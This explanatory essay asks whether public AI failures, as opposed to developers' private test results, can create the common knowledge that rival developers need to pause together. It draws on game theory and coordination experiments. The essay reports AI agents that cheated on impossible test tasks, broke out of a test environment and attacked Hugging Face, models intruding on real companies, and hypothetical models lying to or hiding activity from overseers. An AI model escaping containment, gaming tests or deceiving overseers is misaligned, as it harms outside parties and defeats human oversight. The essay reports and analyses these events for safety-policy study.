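# AI warning shots and internal evidence of misalignment: which can make rival developers hold back together

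## Warning shots, internal evidence and common knowledge

In AI safety, a warning shot is a visible AI failure that is not catastrophic but is evidence of a larger danger. Companies that build advanced AI also collect evidence of danger privately, through their own tests and monitoring. Whether a public failure can lead rival developers to hold back together, where private findings cannot, depends partly on the AI and partly on what people know about what others know.

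Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it lies to its overseers about what it has done. A dozen employees see the result. The developer may publish it, show it to a regulator or keep it private, and its rivals do not know which, or even that there was a result. Now suppose a model already in wide use disrupts hospital booking systems for a week, hides its activity from the operators and makes front-page news. The hospital incident may provide no better evidence about the underlying flaw, and could well provide worse, since nobody controlled the conditions. But every rival has seen it and knows that the others have too. If developers that ignored the private test slowed down after the hospital incident, would it be because they had learned more about AI or something about each other?

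An incident in July 2026 shared features with both cases. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, that the immediate damage was limited, and that many people called the incident a "warning shot". But much of the information outsiders needed to interpret it stayed inside OpenAI. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying that the investigation was still going on.

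### Where the term comes from

*What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on the explanatory website AISafety.info, credits the first use of the term in AI safety writing to *What failure looks like* (2019) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano imagined AI systems that gain influence by being useful but occasionally fail badly, as when an automated corporation takes the money and runs. People would understand the pattern in general terms, but the size of the risk would be hard to estimate and the remedies expensive, so they might not respond "until we have a clear warning shot". He added that a society good at catching small failures early might never get a medium-sized one.

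A year later Daniel Kokotajlo asked on the discussion forum LessWrong, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (2020). He defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI and more supportive of work on it. By "substantial" he meant that more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive would change their minds. His example was an AI system about as smart as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world but takes over only North Korea. Kokotajlo doubted that such an event was likely, because he saw only a narrow range of ability between systems too weak to frighten anyone and systems capable enough to succeed. He thought a system in that range would probably realise it might fail and wait, and he put the chance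 of one gambling anyway at about 5%.

One respondent thought the 50% threshold was too high and said COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics. The same respondent expected many large failures that look like malice but fall far short of an attempt to seize world power. Another pointed out that a very well written book could meet Kokotajlo's definition.

As the remark about the book suggests, if an event counts as a warning shot only when it changes minds, the claim that warning shots change minds is true by definition and cannot be tested. A later LessWrong post, *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, allows that a warning shot may occur without succeeding, which would require it to lead to effective action. It seems better to define a warning shot by what people can see and what it is evidence of, and then investigate its effects on behaviour.

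The related term "fire alarm" comes from a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that there would be none for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Katja Grace (2021) reads him as saying that no future development will make it common knowledge that open alarm about AGI is socially acceptable. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* explains that such an alarm concerns how capable AI has become and usually involves no damage or misbehaviour. So an event can be a warning shot but not a fire alarm if everyone sees the failure and each person still waits for someone else to react.

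### What counts as a warning shot

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats power-seeking as a narrower subject, and a model that cheats on a test is misaligned whether or not it seeks power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are an example of misalignment. *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that roughly a third of the tasks in OpenAI's test were accidentally impossible. It says the agents' training had taught them to keep trying, and those that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had given them the goal of passing the test but had not intended them to break in to achieve it.

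Misuse is different because a person directs the system to do harm and the system complies. A misuse disaster may be far worse than anything at Hugging Face and still be poor evidence of misalignment. It may even strengthen the case for developing AI quickly. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines a terrorist using AI to make a devastating bioweapon, after which the AI companies argue that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build AI for pandemic defence.

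Ordinary product faults are harder to separate out. If a self-driving car fails to recognise a cyclist, better perception would fix the problem. Such a failure is evidence of a larger danger only if there is reason to think the same fault would persist or grow in more capable systems. One incident can contain both a product fault and evidence of a larger danger. At OpenAI, models searched for a hole in the test environment that was itself an engineering problem.

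In a near miss, intervention or luck stops dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. AISafety.info notes that some definitions of a warning shot are broad enough to include an AI system caught trying to escape its safeguards, while narrow ones include only something like mass death. For coordination among rivals, the amount of harm probably matters less than who saw the event. An escape attempt can serve as a warning shot if outsiders witness it, but it is internal evidence if only the developer's staff do.

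Internal evidence consists of test results, monitoring data or incidents that a developer holds and can choose whether to disclose. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that on 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had left a test environment and intruded on real companies. Until then, its rivals had no announcement to react to.

When a developer can choose whether to disclose evidence, people may wonder why it chose as it did. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a game-theoretic paper about two competing laboratories, starts from the worry that a rival will suspect that disclosed evidence exaggerates the risk. In the Hugging Face case, however, the victim disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. OpenAI could decide when to say this, but it could not control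 whether the public learned of the attack.

### Why a worried developer may go on

Restraint can mean pausing, slowing down, or limiting the development or release of AI because of danger. A company's leaders can sincerely believe that their next model is dangerous and still build it. Suppose they think the technology is dangerous whoever builds it. If they stop and a rival does not, the dangerous system still arrives, perhaps somewhat later and from a company they trust less, and they lose revenue and whatever influence they had over how it is built. They therefore do not want to stop alone. If the rival stops too, the danger recedes and neither company loses ground to the other, so they would like to stop together.

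Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to go on if the other does not. People in and around the industry describe their position in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported an emerging view among American developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. About six weeks later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the argument to countries. He said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

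The label "prisoner's dilemma", common in this debate, may be wrong. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would go on even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, because it values winning alone more than safety for both. Martin uses the label in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, but he describes companies that will not slow down by themselves "without some assurance that the other would not take advantage". That is closer to an assurance game. The difference matters because in a true prisoner's dilemma, assurance about the rival would not make a company stop. Public statements are weak evidence of which game the companies are in, because a company that intended to race regardless would also find it convenient to say that it would stop if the others did.

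If developers are in an assurance game, each one's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Besides knowing about the danger itself, each has to know whether the other knows, and whether the other realises that the knowledge is shared. A report by the policy research organisation RAND, based on a simple model of the race to AGI, similarly concludes that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until developers have ways to coordinate that rest on "common knowledge of the global risks".

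### Mutual and common knowledge

Philosophers and economists distinguish mutual knowledge from common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Each student has heard this separately and may think that nobody else knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor will be late. The announcement tells no one anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, and that the others know this too.

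David Lewis explained how people can have common knowledge without holding an endless series of "everyone knows that everyone knows" in their heads. In *Convention* (1969), a book about how customs and languages can exist without explicit agreement, he looked for a public state of affairs from which the whole series follows. In the classroom, it is the student's remark. Everyone present has reason to believe that the student spoke, and the remark gives everyone reason to believe both that all the others heard it and that the instructor will be late. If the students also know that they reason alike, each further level follows from the one before. They need not think the levels through, because Lewis required only that people have reasons to believe, whether or not they ever form the beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later called "common knowledge" an unfortunate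 term, since what a group commonly believes in this way need not be true.

Robert Aumann's "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976) gave economists an exact way to test for common knowledge. To illustrate it with an invented example, suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each run one test on the same type of model. Both know that neither test ever gives a false alarm, and that at least one will detect the danger if it is real. There are four possibilities: both tests detect the danger, only Alder's does, only Birch's does, or there is no danger. In fact, both tests detect it. Both developers therefore know the danger is real, which makes it mutual knowledge. But as far as Alder knows, its own test may have been the only one to detect the danger. Birch would then have a clean result and could not rule out "no danger". The same reasoning applies to Birch, so neither developer knows that the other knows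 the danger is real.

Aumann's test generalises this reasoning. The test starts a list with the true situation and adds every possibility that either party cannot rule out. It then adds every possibility that either party could not rule out if one of those were true, and repeats this step until there are no new possibilities to add. A proposition is common knowledge only if it holds in every possibility on the list. For Alder and Birch the list includes "no danger", so the danger is not common knowledge even though both companies are certain of it.

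Now suppose an accident occurs that could happen only if the danger were real, and both companies watch it on the news along with everyone else. "No danger" drops off the list of possibilities, and the danger becomes common knowledge, even though neither company has learned anything new about the model. Publishing Alder's test result would have had the same effect if Birch had believed it, but with an accident neither company has to take a competitor's word.

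### The event and its meaning

The example generously assumes that both companies take it for granted that such an accident could happen only if the danger were real. Lewis made the corresponding requirement explicit. People must know that they share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information", so that whatever one of them concludes from the public event, the others will conclude too. Without that, a group can have common knowledge that an event happened but lack agreed meaning, which is common knowledge of what the event shows.

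The main theorem of Aumann's paper is that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, update them correctly on what they learn, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates for some proposition, those estimates must be equal. So if rival developers keep disagreeing in public about what an accident showed, at least one of these conditions has failed. They may have started from different assumptions about AI, one of them may be reasoning badly, or the positions they state may not be what they believe.

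Few people doubted that the Hugging Face attack had happened, but they disagreed widely about what it showed. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, quote Nate Soares, who has long called for a halt to work on smarter AI and who took the attack as "a warning shot to not make them smarter". In the same article, Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, expected it to increase the pressure for rigorous testing and better containment. The security company Recorded Future, in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, thought security chiefs should be on alert, though not for the reasons OpenAI suggested. By October, Higgins (2026) was arguing in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had simply not restricted its agents properly, and that people panicked because they believed the industry's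 own story about how powerful the agents were.

Someone who accepts Soares's reading would stop training more capable models, while someone who accepts Higgins's reading would repair the test environment and keep training. A developer that privately agreed with Soares would still have to guess how its competitors had read the event. If it expected them to repair their test environments and keep training, it would have the same reason to keep training as it had before the attack.

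## How common knowledge of danger can let rivals pause together

Alder and Birch, the two invented companies from the earlier example, can be used to calculate how confident a developer must be that its rival will pause before pausing becomes its own better choice. Each company decides whether to pause or continue without seeing the other's choice. The outcome for each depends on both choices and on whether the AI they are building is dangerous. The payoffs below, also invented, represent how much a company would like each outcome, counting everything it cares about, including profit and its own survival.

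| Outcome for one developer | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 |
| It pauses, its rival continues | 0 | 0 |
| It continues, its rival pauses | 3 | 6 |
| Both continue | 1 | 3 |

Suppose AI is dangerous and Alder knows it. If Alder expects Birch to pause, pausing gives Alder 4 and continuing gives it 3. If Alder expects Birch to continue, pausing gives it 0 and continuing gives it 1. Usually Alder will be unsure, so let q be the probability it assigns to Birch pausing. On average, pausing is worth 4q to Alder, and continuing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Pausing is at least as good when 4q ≥ 1 + 2q, or q ≥ 1/2. So even if Alder is certain that AI is dangerous, it will keep building it if it thinks Birch will probably continue too.

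If AI is safe, pausing is still worth 4q, but continuing is worth 6q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 3q, which is larger for any q. A company that believes AI is safe will therefore continue. This means Alder has to consider what Birch believes, and Birch has to consider what Alder thinks Birch believes.

### Why confirming a message is not enough

Alder could tell Birch about the danger and ask for a reply. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in "The Electronic Mail Game" (1989) that this can fail badly. The version here adapts his game to the payoffs above.

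Both companies start out believing there is a 0.3 chance that AI is dangerous. Alder then runs a test and learns whether it is. If AI is safe, no messages are sent. If it is dangerous, the companies' computers automatically exchange messages. Alder's computer sends the first, Birch's confirms it, Alder's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message fails with probability e, which is 0.1 here, so on average nine get through before one fails. Each company then makes its choice knowing how many messages its own computer has sent, but not whether the last one arrived.

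1. If AI is safe, Alder knows this and continues.

2. Suppose Birch has received nothing. Either AI is safe, which had a probability of 0.7, or it is dangerous and the first message failed, which had a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Birch therefore thinks there is a 96% chance (0.7/0.73) that AI is safe and Alder is continuing. Even if Alder always paused when AI was dangerous, pausing would be worth only about 0.16 to Birch, and continuing would be worth 3. Birch continues.

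3. Suppose Alder knows that AI is dangerous but has received no confirmation. Either its message failed, with probability e, or the message arrived and the confirmation failed, with probability (1 − e)e. The chance that the message never arrived is e / (e + (1 − e)e), which simplifies to 1/(2 − e). With e = 0.1 this is about 0.526. If the message never arrived, Birch is in the position described in step 2 and continues. So Birch pauses with a probability of at most 0.474, which is below 1/2, and Alder continues.

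4. Suppose Birch has received the first message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing more. Both companies now know that AI is dangerous, and Birch knows that Alder knows. But there is again a 0.526 chance that Birch's confirmation failed, which would leave Alder in the position described in step 3, where it continues. So Birch continues as well.

The argument then repeats for Alder after one confirmation, for Birch after a second message, and so on. A company waiting for a reply always thinks its own last message is slightly more likely to have failed than the reply, because the reply could be sent only if that message arrived. It therefore expects its rival to continue. Neither company pauses, however many confirmations they exchange, and each gets 1 when it could have had 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* reaches the same kind of result with different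 payoffs and a prior chance of 0.49 instead of 0.3.

Better equipment would not help. As e shrinks, 1/(2 − e) falls towards 1/2 but never reaches it, and with these payoffs anything above 1/2 is enough for the argument to hold. But the margin at each step is small. If Alder has heard nothing back, it gets at most 1.89 on average from pausing and 1.95 from continuing. A real board of directors seems unlikely to continue just because a twelfth confirmation has not arrived. The result is better read as a warning that adding levels of "they know that we know" can leave two companies no closer to acting together.

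The companies fail to pause together partly because each decides for itself at the end. Suppose they had committed in advance, Alder to pause whenever AI was dangerous and Birch to pause if it received at least one message. When AI was dangerous, Alder would then get 3.6 on average and Birch 3.9. Morris and Shin (1996) make this point in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, using a computer science puzzle with the same structure. In the puzzle, two generals can defeat an enemy only by attacking together, and their messengers may go missing. The generals can coordinate most of the time if they can commit themselves beforehand, or if a lone attack is equally bad for both.

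The game's outcome does not depend on automatic confirmations, which few companies use to communicate. Morris and Shin report that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme got the same outcome in 1993 without any messages, from two players who each receive a slightly inaccurate private signal of the payoffs. This version is closer than the game with confirmations to the position of two laboratories running their own tests. Morris's *Faulty Communication* (2000) extends the result to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once, and to more realistic timing of messages.

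### What a public event changes

We can now replace the messages with an accident that both companies watch on the news and that happens if and only if AI is dangerous. For now, we assume that they interpret it the same way.

The reasoning in the mail game started from the case where Birch had heard nothing and was right to continue. Every later step relied on the chance that the other company was one step closer to that case. After the accident, neither company thinks the other might have missed it, so the reasoning cannot start. If Alder expects Birch to pause, Alder gets 4 by pausing and 3 by continuing, and the same is true of Birch. Both pausing is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither company would gain by changing its choice alone.

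In the mail game, too, both companies were certain of the danger once the first message had arrived. The accident also makes each company certain that the other knows of the danger, that the other knows it knows, and so on.

Uncertainty about timing can also prevent coordination. Morris and Shin consider two generals whose clocks do not agree. A message between them is sure to arrive, either at once or after a short delay, but the sender cannot tell when it arrived and the receiver cannot tell when it was sent. Each general would rather wait a little than risk attacking alone, and if the loss from attacking alone is large enough, neither ever attacks. An accident on live television avoids most of this problem because rivals see it at the same time, but a confidential briefing that reaches them on different days does not.

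With more than two developers, a company also needs to know who else has been talking to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe in which people will join a revolt only if enough others do. Suppose four companies in a ring would each pause if at least three of the four did, and each has told its two neighbours this, but not the company opposite. Every company then knows of three willing companies, counting itself, yet none of them pauses. Alder doesn't know whether the company opposite it is willing. If that company were unwilling, Alder's neighbour Birch would know of only two willing companies and would continue. Alder cannot rule this out, so it continues too, and so do the others for the same reason.

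Three of the four can pause together if they have all confided in one another and each knows that the other two have done the same. It is then common knowledge among them that all three are willing to pause, even without a public event. Rivals can therefore get common knowledge from an accident on the news, and perhaps also from talking openly in a small group.

### How near to certainty is near enough

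One can doubt that anyone ever has common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an argument by Harvey Lederman about two people, Alice and Bob, looking at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. For all Alice knows, the mast looks 299 cm tall to Bob. If it did, then for all Bob knew, it would look 298 cm tall to Alice, and so on down. Lederman argues that they therefore lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Daniel Immerman replies that people can often rule out some intermediate heights, which breaks the chain of reasoning. Similar reasoning could apply to how serious an accident looks to two developers watching it.

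Rivals can coordinate after a warning shot even with less than full common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a weaker condition called common p-belief. For a probability p, a fact is common p-belief between two companies if both think it at least p likely to be true, both think it at least p likely that they both think this, and so on without end. In the standard models, common 1-belief amounts to common knowledge.

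Two conditions are enough to establish all these levels at once. The first is that whenever Alder and Birch have both seen the news, each is at least 95% sure that both have seen it. The second is that anyone who has seen the news is at least 95% sure that AI is dangerous. If both conditions hold, the danger is common 0.95-belief whenever both companies have seen the news. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, calls an event "p-evident" if, whenever it occurs, everyone involved gives a probability of at least p that it has occurred. Under the first condition, both companies having seen the news is such an event, with p = 0.95.

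The mail game without confirmations shows how this helps. If AI is dangerous, Alder sends one message, which has a 90% chance of arriving, and Birch never replies. When the message arrives, Birch is certain of the danger, and Alder is 90% sure that Birch has been told. The danger is then common 0.9-belief. If Birch pauses on receiving the message, pausing is worth 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 to Alder, and continuing is worth 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.8. Birch knows that Alder will pause, so it gets 4 by pausing and would get 3 by continuing. Pausing is therefore an equilibrium, and both companies pause in 90% of the cases where AI is dangerous.

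So the companies do better with one unconfirmed message than with unlimited confirmations. Alder accepts a 10% chance of pausing alone because it has no reason to infer anything from Birch's silence, whereas in the original game silence was bad news. Morris and Shin show that with automatic confirmations, what the generals need to know never becomes common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more, however many messages arrive.

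The value of p that Alder and Birch need depends on their payoffs. If both are certain of the danger and unsure only about each other, 1/2 is enough. If the danger is uncertain too, a company that pauses could be wrong about either the danger or its rival. Compared with continuing, pausing gains 1 if AI is dangerous and the rival pauses, loses 1 if AI is dangerous and the rival continues, and loses 2 if AI is safe and the rival pauses. In the worst case the two errors never occur together, so each has probability 1 − p, and the probability that AI is dangerous and the rival pauses is only 2p − 1. The average gain from pausing is then (2p − 1) − (1 − p) − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive when p is above 0.8. Near-certainty works because the expected loss from a small remaining doubt, at any level, is smaller than the expected gain from pausing together. Monderer and Samet's general result,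 as Morris and Shin explain it, is that for any finite game and any equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers its own choice, some value of p below 1 is high enough.

Alder may think it very likely that Birch believes in the danger, and also very likely that Birch thinks Alder believes in it. Morris calls this pattern iterated p-belief and shows that it can hold almost always in cases where common p-belief never holds. Someone can be 90% sure of each of two things but less than 90% sure of both together, and common p-belief requires confidence in the combination. Separate assurances about what each rival believes may therefore not establish common p-belief.

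Morris and Shin also found a case in which near-certainty is not enough. Two friends want to meet on a long street with a bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. The first friend can see the weather, while the second has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability ε. In dry weather, the first friend knows that the second may have the wrong forecast, and so stands a little way towards the restaurant. The best spot is x(dry) = (1 − ε)y(dry) + εy(wet), where y is the spot that the second friend chooses on each forecast. The second friend adjusts similarly in response, which leads the first to adjust again. The only stable outcome is for both to go to the same spot in all weathers, however small ε is.

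Developers can also slow down without pausing. Those that try to slow down in proportion to the danger may be in a position like the friends', while those choosing only between pausing and continuing are not. The comparison is loose, because rival developers do not need to match each other's speed exactly, but it is a reason to think that a simple rule, such as stopping all training above a certain size, would be easier to coordinate on than a graduated one.

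### Why both may still continue

After the accident, the companies are in equilibrium if both pause, but also if both continue. If Alder expects Birch to continue, Alder gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing, and the same is true for Birch. Two companies can therefore have common knowledge that AI is dangerous and still go on building it, each correctly expecting the other to do the same. Common knowledge makes joint restraint possible, but something else has to lead the companies to expect it of each other, such as a public promise, a past agreement or a government demand.

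The same problem arises in a more realistic model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the more capable firm moves beyond what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The risk per year, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as that gap widens. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is, meaning that the leading firm stops at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. In between, both are equilibria, and the model does not determine which one the firms will end up in.

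Fudenberg and Koh's formulas also give an idea of how large the risk must be for two equally matched firms to both be better off pacing. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race, and that safety research moves at half the top speed of AI development. Profits would then grow by 10% a year if both firms kept pace with safety research. Pacing is better for both only if racing carries an effective risk of disaster of at least 10% a year. This threshold is very high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

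### When continuing alone pays too well

The result is different if a company that continues alone when AI is dangerous gets 5 instead of 3, with the rest of the table unchanged. A company might value continuing alone this highly because it expects to win the whole market and trusts itself to control what it builds. Pausing is still worth 4q on average, but continuing is now worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Continuing is better by exactly 1, whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies will continue even if an accident makes the danger common knowledge. Each then gets 1, although each would get 4 if both paused.

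The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ here only in the size of x, the payoff from continuing alone. A company that is certain of the danger should pause if it thinks the chance q that its rival will pause is at least 1/(5 − x). That threshold is one in three when x is 2, one in two when x is 3, and two in three when x is 3.5. When x is 4, a company that is sure its rival will pause is indifferent between pausing and continuing, and above 4 it should continue even then. So an event that made winning alone look somewhat less attractive could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a large commercial prize could do the reverse.

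Companies that face each other repeatedly may hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alder and Birch each decide every three months whether to pause or continue, and each will continue for good once it catches the other continuing. If Alder breaks the pause, it gains 1 now and loses 3 in every later round, so it should keep the pause as long as it gives each round at least a quarter of the weight of the one before. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that the threat of racing later can give firms a reason to pace themselves now. But the threat works only if each company can see what the other is doing and neither can win outright before its rival notices.

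### Which game AI developers are in

Even sincere public statements from the AI industry usually fit both games. In the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which Axios reported in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. Signatories argued that no laboratory could slow down alone, which fits both games because a company that pauses alone gets 0 in each. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. These endorsements also fit both games, because companies in either game prefer 4 each to 1 each. Even a company in a prisoner's dilemma could therefore sincerely support a law that slowed every company, including itself.

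The case for seeing the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma comes mainly from people writing about countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the RAND report mentioned earlier, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Both tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. If the perceived risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still accelerate. The report calls for common knowledge of the risks, but its model cannot test that recommendation because it assumes both countries already have the same information and view of the dangers.

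Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma but think the description is wrong. They argue that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, that it makes a country's opponents more likely to race, and that supporters overestimate what the winner would gain. In the table's terms, they think the payoff for continuing alone is lower than it looks. Others go further and call the race a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit this view to Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman and to a 2025 paper by Young.

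Roussel and colleagues think the game depends on the circumstances. In their model, two states can pause work on superintelligence or race towards it, and racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states see the harm from losing control as small compared with the advantage of winning, both race, and this case includes the prisoner's dilemma. If they see the harm as very large, both pause without needing any assurance. Between these cases is an assurance game, which the paper calls "Trust". Nearly equal rivals are the most tempted to race. In a lopsided case, the leader pauses out of fear while the state behind it races in the hope of overtaking, so common knowledge of the danger would stop only one of them. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a joint pause at present, but that it is growing as people come to see loss of control as more harmful.

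Developers may also prefer racing together to pausing together. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Only the risk of disaster, which builds up over the rounds, gives them a shared reason for caution. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. Developers who put the risk lower than that would have no reason to coordinate on a pause.

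Secrecy can also affect which game developers are in. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the table, this would raise the payoff for continuing alone from 3 towards 5. So even developers with common knowledge of the danger might need a way to check that their rivals had paused.

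If Roussel and colleagues are right that the game depends on how bad the players think losing control would be, a frightening event could help by lowering what each company expects to gain by continuing alone and by letting each see that the other's expectations have fallen too. A private test result can lower expectations for the company that ran the test. Suppose a test persuades Alder that continuing alone is worth 3 and not 5, but Birch has not seen the result and still thinks it is worth 5. Birch will continue whatever Alder does, and if Alder realises this, it will continue as well.

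## Why visible and vivid events become known to everyone

If Alder's discovery had come from an accident on the news, Birch would have seen it too. Such an accident is usually both public, meaning that people who see it can tell that others see it too, and vivid, meaning that people find it striking, remember it and talk about it. So far, the argument for joint restraint has relied only on the accident being public, because both companies were assumed to be watching.

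### Publicity

In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) argues that public ceremonies, rallies and popular broadcasts not only deliver a message but also show audience members what the others know. In one example, two colleagues are riding home on a crowded bus, separated by other passengers, when a friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. One sees her colleague look up at the shout but can't tell whether her colleague has seen her, so she stays on the bus. The two may therefore both go home even though they both heard the invitation.

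Chwe distinguishes a ceremony's publicity from its content. A royal procession may strengthen a king's authority through its content, by associating him with sacred things, but it also shows the crowd how many other people have come. He thinks publicity explains some features of rituals that convey little information. Someone who hears a phrase repeated knows that others are more likely to have heard it. People sitting in a circle can see that everyone else is paying attention.

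Chwe looked for evidence in the advertising of what he called "social" goods. These are more attractive if other people buy them too, either because they work better that way, like a credit card, or because people consume them together, like beer. He counted the commercials shown between 1989 and 2000 during the Super Bowl, the most watched regular event on American television. There were 86 for beer, 71 for soft drinks and 70 for cars, but only two each for batteries, motor oil and breakfast cereal. Among 119 brands advertised on three networks over three months in 1988 and 1989, the makers of social goods chose more popular programmes and paid more per viewer. They may have been paying for viewers who knew that many others were watching.

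This evidence is only suggestive. Chwe says that his sample was neither random nor representative and that he classified the brands in a fairly ad hoc way. Of the 18 brands he counted as social, 13 were beers, so the result may partly reflect something particular to beer. The psychologist Pinker (2025) reports in his book on common knowledge, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, that Chwe used statistical controls for audience size and other confounding factors.

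Publicity can spread false beliefs as well as true ones. In an example from Chwe, the early theatre publicist Harry Reichenbach learned which two plays a rival theatre would open with. He placed a newspaper advertisement saying his client would not revive them because half the town already knew the cues. Nobody in town had seen either play, but each reader now thought that everyone else had. A badly misreported AI accident could similarly lead developers to pause together over a danger that did not exist.

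### Experiments with messengers and loudspeakers

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested the effect of publicity more directly. Its four experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers or bakers. A baker could earn a small, certain profit from dinner rolls, or a larger one from hot dog buns if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would make them only if the price of hot dogs was high enough.

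The price was high, and the experimenters varied what participants knew about each other's knowledge of it. In the private knowledge condition, a messenger told the participant the price, and the participant did not know whether the partner had heard it. In a second condition, the participant also knew that the partner knew the price. In a third, the participant also knew that the partner knew that the participant knew it. In the last, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

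Thomas told the Harvard Gazette in *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% of people tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, the Association for Psychological Science's report of a talk by co-author Pinker, gives slightly different figures: about 10% with private knowledge, just under half in both shared-knowledge conditions, and about 90% with common knowledge.

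About half of the participants in the shared conditions took the risk of cooperating, although perfectly logical players would have cooperated no more than in the private condition, for the same reason that confirmations do not help in the electronic mail game. If their partners had behaved like people with private knowledge, only about 15% of those partners would have cooperated, and most of the risks would not have paid off. The loudspeaker still led many participants to cooperate who had held back when they had only a few levels of shared knowledge.

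People seem to infer common knowledge from a public event without working through each level of "I know that you know". For *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) gave 60 people stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one, the two are talking in their garden when a car crashes in front of them. Across the public versions of the stories, participants were on average 88% confident that Edward knew about the event. They were 76% confident of a two-level belief about Sally's knowledge, such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", and 73% confident of a six-level one. In a second study, using animated videos, 89.5% agreed that even an 18-level belief was justified when the characters had watched an event together, compared with 17.5% when each had seen it without knowing about the other.

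That 17.5% were mistaken, as were the participants who gave some credence to shallower beliefs in the private version. They assumed that the characters knew more about each other than they actually did. Two of the three researchers made a similar error while designing the second study, and the third noticed it. A developer that has seen an alarming test result could likewise assume that its rivals already know about the problem and mistake their silence for indifference.

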